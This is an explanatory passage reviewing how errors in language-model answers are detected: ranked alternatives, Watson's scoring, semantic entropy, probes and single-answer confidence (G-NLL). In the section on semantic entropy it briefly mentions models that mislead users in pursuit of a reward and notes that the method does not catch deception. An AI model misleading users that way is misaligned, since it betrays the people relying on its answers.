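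The final version of Watson therefore considered candidates of any type and scored the type later, as one of more than 100 kinds of evidence. More than ten components each gave a candidate a type score, but most could only count evidence for the right type, not against it. A candidate of the wrong type could still rank highly if it matched the clue in other ways. IBM accepted this because scoring by type produced better results than filtering by type.

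Separately, eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* reports that Watson gave category names little weight because, according to project leader David Ferrucci, they "only weakly suggest" the answer. A reader of The New Atlantis checked old games and found a "U.S. Cities" category in which one response was "What is Maine?"

Still, Chu-Carroll and colleagues say that Watson could take the type of answer from the category as well as from the clue. The Computing Community Consortium (2011) reported that for some categories it also used "in-category learning" to infer the type of answer required. That makes the "Name the Decade" list harder to excuse, since the category states the type.

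The defence explains how Hawking got onto the list better than it explains how he came second. The evidence Watson scored included dates, which should have counted heavily against Hawking. But second place may not mean much if all the remaining candidates were worse. Watson also estimated each candidate's chance of being right separately, so "eavesdropper" could have 79% and "eavesdropping" 49%, even though these add up to more than 100%. The two Wynns reflect a difficulty that *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012) acknowledges. Some candidates are equivalent, and the system has to recognise this to combine their evidence.

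When a language model answers from memory, the same network produces and scores the candidates, so an absurd answer such as "kangaroo" for the capital of Australia can't be attributed to a separate search step. Decoding can still distort the list, but a high probability for an absurd answer is stronger evidence about a language model's understanding than an absurd runner-up was about Watson's.

### Second guesses in people

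Psychologists studied second choices long before Watson. *Decision Processes in Perception* (Swets, Tanner and Birdsall, 1961) describes experiments in which a faint light appeared in one of four time intervals. Observers chose the interval they thought contained the light, then gave a second choice.

The researchers wanted to test the idea of a sensory threshold, below which a light leaves no impression at all. If that idea were right, an observer who picked the wrong one of four intervals must have been guessing, and a second choice among the remaining three would be right a third of the time. Observers' second choices after an error were right more often than that.

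Signal detection theory, which the three researchers helped to develop, explains this by assuming that every interval, even one with no light, leaves an impression of some strength. Suppose the light produces an impression of strength 6, while random noise produces 3, 4 and 7 in the other intervals. The observer wrongly picks the 7 but ranks the correct interval second.

The result ruled out a threshold so high that noise almost never crosses it, but not a lower one that noise often crosses. With a lower threshold, an observer could have detected something in two intervals and picked the wrong one first.

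So a second choice can reveal partial information even when the first is wrong. But all four options in the experiment were time intervals, so the observers could not give an answer of the wrong kind. Most studies of ranked lists in language models have also measured whether lower-ranked answers contain information about which answer is right.

### How close the right answer came

Kamfonas and Alon (2022), in *What Can Secondary Predictions Tell Us?*, measured how far down a model's list of answers the first correct one appears. They called this position the Golden Rank and counted from 0, so a correct answer in second place has a rank of 1. They used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a model must find the answer to a question in a passage or report that it isn't there. They recorded only the top ten answers and assigned a rank of 10 if none of them was correct.

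The study covered 16 runs of models from five families, all small and old by current standards. Some runs were the same model with more training. Of about 11,900 questions, all 16 runs got 39% right, and 4% defeated every run. For each run, the researchers also calculated the median Golden Rank on the questions it got wrong, interpolating between whole ranks. These are the results for the five models that they tested as published:

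| Model | Questions answered exactly right | Median rank of the right answer after an error |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 80.9% | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa | 79.9% | 2.2 |
| Longformer | 79.9% | 3.1 |
| Electra | 77.6% | 4.4 |
| DistilBERT | 66.3% | 4.0 |

Electra was much more accurate than DistilBERT, yet its errors were slightly further from the right answer. Models' errors also tended to move further from the right answer as training improved their accuracy. Kamfonas and Alon suggest that training first turns the near misses into right answers, which leaves only the harder questions among the errors. A model whose errors are far from the right answer may therefore be either a poor model or a good one whose near misses have already been corrected by training.

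The median rank was also a poor guide to which models to combine. When five models voted, the five with the best median ranks got 81.8% of answers exactly right. The five with the best scores on a standard accuracy measure got 84.0%, and the best single model got 80.9%.

Two of the lists in the paper show why rank can be misleading. In one, the model wrongly predicted, with a probability of 99%, that the passage contained no answer. The right answer came second and so had a Golden Rank of 1, the closest possible miss, but its probability was only 0.5%. In the other, the model correctly answered "vertebrates", and its next three choices were "rtebrates", "brates" and "ve", each with a probability below 0.005%. The model builds its answers by choosing where in the passage to start and stop, so it will list nonsensical fragments of words if it has to produce ten answers. Judging whether a runner-up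 counts against a model therefore requires knowing its probability as well as its rank.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, compared the right answer's rank with the model's confidence. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. The questions shared 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. When a model answered wrongly, Rana asked the question again with four options, in four orders. Rana counted the error as a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of the orders, and as a gap in the model's knowledge otherwise. A model choosing at random would get at least three right about 5% of the time.

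Rana then tested which scores could distinguish near misses from gaps. One was the right answer's rank among all candidates of its kind, ordered by the probability the model gave each candidate's first token. Another was top-answer confidence, measured here as the average log probability of the tokens in the model's reply.

| Model | Share of errors that were near misses | AUROC of the right answer's rank | AUROC of top-answer confidence |
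|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Here AUROC is the probability that a score places a random near miss ahead of a random gap. The rank separated the two fairly well in every model, but confidence was close to chance in two of them. The smallest model's figures are less reliable because it had few near misses.

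Rana also saw the difference inside the networks. When a model gives several questions the same answer, its internal states as it starts to answer them tend to be similar. Rana averaged these states to get a typical state for each answer. In a near miss, the right answer's typical state was usually the nearest or second nearest to the model's state partway through the network. In a gap, its median rank was between fourth and eighth. This rank distinguished the two kinds of error about as well as the right answer's rank in the final output.

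The comparison has a serious limitation for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because the right answer's rank can be computed only when the right answer is already known. Confidence can be computed from the model's output alone. The test also covered only errors, so it does not show that a list of alternatives separates right answers from wrong ones better than confidence does.

The high scores are also less surprising than they look, because the two tests measure similar things. Picking the right option from four means preferring it to three others, and ranking it high among 24 countries means preferring it to most of them. The study does establish that a model's probabilities for the answers it did not give contain information about what it knows, and that its confidence in its reply leaves out much of this information.

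### Telling bad answers from worse ones

A model that understands a question should also have sensible preferences among wrong answers. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks where some errors are clearly worse than others. One task was to find the shortest route through a network. If that route has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The other tasks were filling three blanks with names that satisfy a set of facts, writing short biographies, and answering common-sense questions.

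Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each produced ten answers to every question. The researchers discarded the right answers, paired the remaining ones, and checked how often different methods picked the less wrong answer in each pair. Guessing would succeed half the time.

The models' token probabilities were little better than guessing for picking the less wrong of two answers. Even among the pairs with the largest differences in probability, the more probable answer was the less wrong one 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Choosing the answer that appeared more often among the ten samples picked the less wrong one 56% to 57% of the time. Choosing the longer answer was no better than chance.

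Asking a model to grade the answers worked better. GPT-4o scored each answer for correctness, and its preference was right for 64% of pairs in the half with the largest score differences and 71% in the top tenth. It did best on the fill-in-the-blank task and was often close to chance on the common-sense questions. All three models are far weaker than those of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

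The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B to prefer the less wrong answer in such pairs, without showing it any right ones. Up to 7% of its answers became correct. This resembles the digit experiment by Hinton and colleagues, in which a small network learned about 3s from the probabilities a larger one gave to wrong labels. However, the preferences used to train Llama came from GPT-4o's judgements or from the known answers, so the improvement doesn't show that Llama's own ranking of wrong answers was informative.

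These results count against reading understanding from the order of a model's alternatives. A model may be able to identify the better of two wrong answers and still not give it a higher probability. The results are less conclusive about whether the alternatives are plausible. A route of length 11 and a route of length 8 are both routes, so ranking the longer one higher is a different failure from naming an animal as a capital city.

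### Right answers that the list leaves out or ranks too low

A gap between what a model can judge and what it produces also appears in work on factual knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions, each with a single, hard-to-guess answer, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and for 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong.

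The researchers wanted to know whether the models contained the right answers anyway. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones. If sampling had missed the right answer, they added it to the list, and then they used the probe to rank all the candidates. They counted an answer as fully known if the probe ranked every correct version of it above every wrong candidate.

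The score for each question is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, never appeared in 1,000 samples. The two right answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs. The model's probabilities ordered three pairs correctly, while the probe ordered all eight correctly and ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

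In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Averaged over the three models, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method based on the model's outputs, but the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

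The probe had learned from labelled examples, so its success shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model could use it to answer. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even so, the study weakens the inference that a model lacks the relevant knowledge when the right answer is missing from its list of alternatives. The model may still contain the knowledge needed to recognise an answer that is missing from 1,000 samples, and ten samples would miss even more right answers.

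A right answer can also be on the list with a misleadingly low probability. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models on lists with several correct options. These models divide a total probability of 1 among options the user supplies, rather than writing text. On average, the most probable correct option was 55 to 74 percentage points ahead of the least probable correct one.

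In one example, the models had to choose every passage that helps answer whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. The question required two passages, one with each player's date of birth. All three models gave more than 0.90 to the passage about Rubin and less than 0.10 to the one about Sharapova.

Some correct options may deserve more probability because they are more relevant, so Munot also gave the models five identical copies of one correct option. An even split would give each copy 20%. The average difference between the most and least probable copies ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points. Two of the models chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of cases, so their probabilities depended heavily on the order of the list.

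The models' rankings were often better than their probabilities. The models placed every correct option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of lists. But in 28% to 50% of those well-ordered lists, at least one correct option received less probability than an equal split among all the options would have given it, so a user who ignored everything below that level would have discarded a correct answer.

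Models that generate text may not show the same bias towards the first option, because they usually have no list to choose from. But their probabilities must also add up to 1, so a higher probability for one correct answer leaves less for the others in the same way. A runner-up with 5% may be an answer that the model scores as almost certainly wrong, or another correct answer whose probability is low because the first has most of it.

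### Asking people whether the alternatives make sense

Neither rank nor probability measures how plausible an answer is. The most direct way to measure that is to ask people. Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, collecting 5,000 ratings for 250 questions from two common-sense tests. The scale ran from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each person saw only one of a question's options, so nobody could compare it with the others.

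One question describes Ash, who failed a test, retook it and did better, and asks how Ash will feel. On average, people rated the plausibility of "proud" at 4.8, "relieved" at 4.2 and "accomplished" at 3.6, but the official answer was not "proud". In 22% of the questions, the option people found most plausible was not the official answer. Many of these questions were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit.

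The ratings were related to accuracy. On one of the tests, nine language models averaged 84% on questions where the official answer was rated the most plausible, and 54% on the others. People's accuracy also fell, from 94% to 71%. These results are more informative about the questions than about the models, because the answer options came with the test. They do show that people can rate individual answers for plausibility, although agreement was only moderate on questions about social situations.

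The same method would work on a model's own lower-ranked candidates. However, none of the three studies (this one, the Dutch puzzle study and the one by Mozafari and colleagues) had people rate those candidates and then checked whether the ratings predicted how well the model did on other questions. They therefore don't directly test the claim that sensible alternatives show understanding.

A direct test would have people rate the plausibility of several models' second to fifth answers without seeing the first. It would then compare the models on questions where they were equally confident in their top answers, to see whether the models with more plausible alternatives did better on rewordings of those questions and on related ones. Holding confidence equal matters because models may give more sensible alternatives on easy questions, where their top answers are also more reliable.

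## How semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning

With a current chatbot, the alternatives come mostly from repeated samples instead of a ranked list. Semantic entropy measures how much these samples disagree in meaning. Answers that say the same thing are grouped into a meaning cluster, and the entropy is calculated over the clusters, as in the Canberra example. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues published a larger test of it in *Nature* a year later.

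### From ten answers to one number

The calculation starts with about ten answers to the same question, sampled with only the random seed changed. Farquhar and colleagues drew them at temperature 1, with truncation. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and marked only that answer right or wrong.

The software then sorts the ten answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, which means that neither could be true without the other. The test has to run in both directions because one answer may contain an extra claim. "Canberra, which is south-west of Sydney" entails "Canberra", but "Canberra" doesn't entail the longer answer. A second language model classifies each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its input includes the question, because an answer like "Paris" isn't a complete statement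 on its own.

The software compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster. An answer that matches in both directions joins that cluster, and an answer that matches none starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer.

Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes their entropy:

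$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log_2 P(c \mid x)$$

Here x is the question, s is an answer and c is a cluster. The papers use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit of entropy. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues average the log probabilities of each answer's tokens, though they admit that this has little theoretical justification.

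Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, but a discrete version of semantic entropy works without them. It replaces each cluster's probability with the fraction of sampled answers in that cluster. In the *Nature* experiments, it performed about as well as the full version.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, in various wordings, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

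$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

With ten samples, the lowest possible value is 0 bits and the highest is 3.32. A mistake in the sorting can move the result a long way:

| How the software sorts the ten answers | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 7, 2, 1 | 1.16 bits |
| It splits the Canberra answers in two | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.85 bits |
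| It merges Sydney with Melbourne | 7, 3 | 0.88 bits |
| It merges Sydney with Canberra | 9, 1 | 0.47 bits |

The 2023 paper used a different formula, which averaged the clusters' negative log probabilities with equal weight. In the example, that gives 2.05 bits instead of 1.16, because the single Melbourne answer counts as much as the seven Canberra ones. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) pointed out the mistake. Weighting each cluster by its probability raised the AUROC in all 12 of their comparisons. On two standard question sets, the gain was 0.014 to 0.027. The *Nature* paper also weights the clusters.

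### How the sorting fails

Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment model against their own judgement on 300 answers from each of two question sets. It was right about 93% of the time on trivia and 95% on questions about a passage.

At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were meaningless combinations of words from the passage, and the entailment model's accuracy fell to 61%. So the method works only when most samples are plausible. If a model produced absurd alternatives, semantic entropy would become unreliable, and its value wouldn't show what had gone wrong.

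The result can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the entailment model classifies "October 1998" as equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "1998", but doesn't classify those two as equivalent to each other. If "October 1998" comes first, all three answers end up in one cluster. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" gets its own cluster. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say it made no noticeable difference in practice.

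Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate clusters and flagged a likely error. Entropy over wordings, normally the worse measure, correctly didn't flag one. Whether the two answers mean the same thing depends on why someone is asking, which the entailment test doesn't take into account.

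### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open family of models, on about 8,000 trivia questions and 8,000 reading-comprehension questions. When the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, got a trivia question wrong, its ten sampled answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings, compared with 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

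Another score they tried was the gap in probability between the two most probable answers that beam search found. Its AUROC with a 13-billion-parameter model on the passage questions was 0.54, barely better than guessing. One reason was that the second answer could be the first in other words, such as "Edison" after "Thomas Edison". The gap between two such answers was often similar to the gap between two answers that disagreed.

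In the broader *Nature* experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used five question sets, covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biology and medicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. They removed any accompanying passages to make the questions harder. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 400 questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4 marked the answers against a reference.

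| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, counted by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten samples, shown to the model | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | Ten samples, not grouped by meaning | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | The model's internal state, plus examples marked right or wrong | 0.687 |

In P(True), the model assesses its own answer. The prompt contains the question, the sampled answers under the label "brainstormed ideas", and one proposed answer. The model chooses between "True" and "False", and the score is the probability it gives to "True". In one example from Kuhn and colleagues, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The ideas include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the proposed answer is James Monroe. The method works poorly without solved examples, so the prompt starts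 with up to 20 of them.

Semantic entropy consistently led, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It also needs no training, whereas the trained classifier did even worse when its training and test questions came from different sets.

But three of the four methods use the same ten samples, so the result mainly shows that counting by meaning uses them better than the two alternatives do. None of the methods is simply the probability of the top answer, so the experiment can't show that alternative answers are better than top-answer confidence. In some later comparisons, semantic entropy loses its lead. Farquhar and colleagues also noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might catch up in very capable models.

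### Disagreement between sensible answers

One of the paper's examples is the medical question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. The model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, another mutant form of KRAS. Both answers would seem equally plausible to a reader without specialist knowledge.

Another question was about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. The model's answers were all things a protein might do, including inhibiting a growth pathway, organising the cell's skeleton, regulating the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and controlling the breakdown of fats. Semantic entropy was high, correctly flagging the answer as unreliable.

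In both cases the model understood what kind of answer the question called for but didn't know the fact. Semantic entropy measures only whether the model knew the fact. The score would be the same if the stray answers were "Paris" instead of "G12D", just as the invented models A and B had the same entropy although only A's alternatives were plausible. High semantic entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood a question, and in the published examples it nearly always comes from sensible answers.

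### The errors it is meant to catch

Farquhar and colleagues claim only that semantic entropy detects confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. They exclude consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions, as well as systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model misleads the user in pursuit of a reward. In all these cases, a model may give the same wrong answer every time, so its entropy stays low. Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that the method doesn't protect against deception.

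The experiments counted every wrong answer as an error, whether or not it was a confabulation, so the AUROC of 0.790 includes mistakes that semantic entropy wasn't meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

They also infer that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error, because semantic entropy outperformed the trained classifier even though the classifier could in principle have learned to spot every kind. This is suggestive, but the classifier had only 400 training questions per set and may have been a poor detector. Confabulations could also make up a different share of errors in newer models.

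### Turning a biography into questions

A paragraph makes many claims, so two versions of it will rarely mean exactly the same thing. Sampling it sentence by sentence doesn't help, because one version may mention a person's family where another mentions their job. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by turning the paragraph into questions.

They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The procedure then had five steps:

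1. GPT-4 broke each biography into separate factual claims, 150 in total.
2. For each claim, it wrote six questions that the claim might answer.
3. It answered each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions became the claim's score.

So each claim needed 18 new answers. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers gave that question the maximum uncertainty.

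The researchers checked the claims by hand and found that 45 were wrong. Semantic entropy identified the wrong claims better than a version of P(True) did, and better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) had a slight advantage only after the system discarded the 20% of claims rated least reliable. The researchers conclude that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work suggested, because the variation among their answers contains this information even when a direct question doesn't elicit it.

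The test was small, with one model and 45 wrong claims. The researchers say that most of the procedure's errors came from writing the questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. They also had to loosen the entailment test, so that two answers counted as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would have put the two BSkyB dates in the same cluster.

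### Grading similarity

Strict clusters treat every difference in meaning as equally large. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "apple", "granny smith" and "house", which semantic entropy would count as three unrelated answers. Its method uses degrees of similarity instead.

It puts the similarities between all the answers in a table, or matrix, scaled so that the diagonal adds up to 1. It then computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction of meaning. Suppose half of a model's answers give one meaning, half give another, and the two have a similarity of s between 0 and 1. The matrix and its eigenvalues are

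$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5s \\ 0.5s & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1 \pm s}{2}$$

If the meanings are unrelated, s is 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the same as semantic entropy. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If s is 1, the entropy is 0. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of similarities can always reproduce semantic entropy, so their measure generalises it.

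They tested it on 60 combinations of model and question set, where it beat semantic entropy significantly more often than not. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 70B Chat, one of the two largest models:

| Question set | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Google searches | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
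| School arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Trivia | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 0.03. The gain over semantic entropy is clear, but so is P(True)'s improvement, since it scored higher than semantic entropy on four of the five sets. With Falcon 40B, P(True) scored higher on only two.

Graded similarity, as Nikitin and colleagues built it, mostly doesn't give a model more credit for a plausible answer like G12D than for an implausible one like Paris. Their similarities come from the same entailment test, with 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, added over both directions. The two BSkyB dates, which differ in detail, would normally get 1.5 points out of 2, because one entails the other and the reverse is neutral. "The target is G12C" and "the target is G12D" would normally count as contradicting each other and get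 0, even though both are plausible.

In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) let an answer belong partly to several clusters, which removes the dependence on order. They combine embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts on similar topics close together, with an entailment test, because embeddings alone can rate conflicting statements as similar. They report more stable estimates when there are few samples or the judgements of similarity are noisy.

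### Estimating it from fewer samples

Generating ten extra answers to every question makes a system much more expensive to run, but with fewer samples, simple counting gives a cruder estimate of entropy. Two samples can only give 0 bits or 1 bit, and two matching answers give the same 0 as ten matching answers, although ten are much better evidence that the model's answers always have the same meaning.

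*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, Spotify, 2025) addresses this with Bayesian statistics. The method assigns probabilities to the possible distributions over meanings, updates them with each sampled answer, and uses them to calculate the expected entropy. Suppose a question has two possible meanings and every split between them is equally likely at the start. The expected entropy is 0.66 bits after two matching answers and 0.36 bits after ten.

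The full method uses the model's probabilities, since a meaning must be at least as probable as all its sampled wordings combined. It also keeps sampling until its entropy estimate is precise enough, so questions whose entropy is harder to estimate get more samples.

Across three models and four question sets, the method needed 59% as many samples as the original to reach the same AUROC. The advantage was larger with fewer samples. Averaged over the 12 model and question-set combinations, its AUROC was 0.75 against 0.68 for counting with two samples per question, and 0.78 against 0.76 with five.

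Ciosek and colleagues were surprised that their estimate of semantic entropy was often competitive even with one sample. One sample can't show disagreement, so the method relies on the probability of that answer, which makes it very similar to a confidence score. If the probability is close to 1, the entropy must be close to 0.

Another way to reduce the number of samples needed is to search deliberately for answers with different meanings. The method of Aichberger and colleagues takes the model's first answer and finds a word whose replacement would change the meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little, but replacing "Einstein" changes the claim. The method chooses a replacement to which the model assigns a fairly high probability, has the model finish the sentence from there, and corrects the probabilities to account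 for the forced replacement.

On questions about a passage, ten answers produced this way contained 74% more meanings than ten ordinary samples. The extra meanings barely improved error detection on the passage and trivia questions, where the AUROC rose by less than 0.01 over the corrected version of semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA, the test built around misconceptions, it rose by 0.06 to 0.10. For someone who also wants to see a model's most probable rival answers, the search may be more useful than these scores indicate.

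### Predicting it from internal states

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. Training uses ten sampled answers per question but doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Once trained, the classifier needs no extra samples, only the internal state from a single answer.

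The probes usually predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. The highest scores are partly misleading because the biology and medicine set contains many yes-or-no questions. These leave little room for disagreement, so a probe can do well just by recognising them. A separate test gives better evidence that the probes had learned something general. The researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy. The probe's predictions also fell, even though its training data included no questions with passages.

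The probes worked almost as well on the model's state just before it began to answer. This supports the idea, from Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration, that a model can often predict the spread of its own answers before writing any of them.

Kossen and colleagues also compared their probes with similar ones trained to predict whether an answer was right. Both kinds detected errors about equally well on familiar question sets, but on new ones the probes trained on semantic entropy had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from sampled answers. A probe also returns only a number, so nobody can use it to check whether the alternative answers were sensible.

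Classifiers trained on a model's internal states have sometimes detected hallucinations better than sampling methods. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and one such classifier outperformed both semantic entropy and another sampling method. The models made many more errors in the languages with less training text, but the detectors' performance fell much less than the models' accuracy.

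That comparison may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Datta and colleagues grouped answers by embedding similarity instead of by entailment, which could merge conflicting answers, as Li and Du describe. The classifier also had the advantage of training on answers marked right or wrong in the test language, and it did poorly in other languages when trained only on English examples.

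## Do the alternatives beat confidence in the top answer?

On short factual questions, the probability of one greedy answer predicts errors about as well as the spread of ten sampled answers, and sometimes better. Alternatives are more useful when software compares each of them with the answer the user sees, and perhaps also when a model has to work towards its answer. But which method predicts errors better depends on how researchers grade the answers, and almost all the evidence comes from small open models. These tests also measure only agreement between answers, so they can't show whether sensible runners-up are a better sign of understanding than a confident top answer.

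Many early studies, including Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* experiments, didn't test the plain probability of the greedy answer. Farquhar and colleagues couldn't have included it in their GPT-4 test, because the model's probabilities weren't available at the time. In their paper on scoring a single answer, Aichberger and colleagues list six more studies that left out all single-answer scores.

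### Why one answer might be enough

Their argument starts from scoring rules. A scoring rule sets the penalty that a set of probabilities receives for each possible outcome. It is proper if nobody can expect a lower penalty by stating probabilities other than the true ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model, and use it to score the probabilities of a "true" model that perfectly matches the source of the text. Nobody has the true model, so average over every model that might be it, weighted by how probable each one is given the training data.
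2. Split this average penalty into two parts. The first is the penalty the model should expect if its own probabilities are right. The second grows with the difference between the model and the other candidates.
3. Drop the second part, as most researchers do, because estimating it would mean comparing vast numbers of possible networks.
4. Choose a penalty. If it is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, the first part is entropy. If it is 0 when the drawn answer is the most probable one and 1 otherwise, the first part is 1 minus the probability of the most probable answer.

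The last quantity needs only one answer. Aichberger and colleagues use the negative logarithm of that answer's probability, which ranks questions in the same order. Searching all possible texts for the most probable one is impractical, so they use the greedy answer and call the result G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} \, p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The answer "Charles Darwin" has a probability of 0.855, so its G-NLL is 0.16 using natural logarithms. In the American city example, greedy decoding finds "New York" at 0.30 and misses "Boston" at 0.40, so G-NLL is 1.20 instead of the exact value, 0.92.

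Both penalties are proper, so the argument shows that a single-answer score is as principled as entropy, but not that it predicts errors better. The argument also treats every wording as a separate answer. The same steps applied to meanings give the probability of the most probable meaning, which takes several samples to estimate. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the meaning-based score for later work.

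They also argue that the probability of the top answer is easier to estimate than entropy. They simulated 2,000 artificial models with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token answers, small enough to calculate the exact values. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum probability, while entropy estimates from several samples still varied considerably. So G-NLL may have an advantage in practice partly because it can be computed accurately.

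### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues tested six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The questions came from trivia, Google searches and school arithmetic. The models answered once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. The researchers graded the short answers both by word overlap with a reference answer and by using Llama 3.1 70B as a judge. They graded the full sentences only with the Llama judge. Six models and three combinations of answer length and grading method make 18 settings.

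| Score | Answers needed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | One greedy answer | 0.721 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Ten samples | 0.707 |
| Semantic entropy, probabilities averaged over tokens | Ten samples | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy, probabilities not averaged | Ten samples | 0.690 |
| Entropy over wordings, probabilities not averaged | Ten samples | 0.677 |

The *Nature* paper averaged over tokens, so 0.703 is the fairer figure for its main method. G-NLL had the highest score in 13 of the 18 settings, but its lead over the best sampling method was statistically significant in only five.

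All five of G-NLL's losses came from three models. Semantic entropy did better on the instruction-tuned 70B Llama in every setting, and on both versions of Falcon for full sentences. The largest gap was on sentences from that Llama, where G-NLL scored 0.562 and discrete semantic entropy 0.600. Phrasing may explain part of G-NLL's trouble with sentences, since a sentence's probability also depends on how it is worded. It can't be the whole explanation, because G-NLL led 0.649 to 0.571 on sentences from the base version of the same model.

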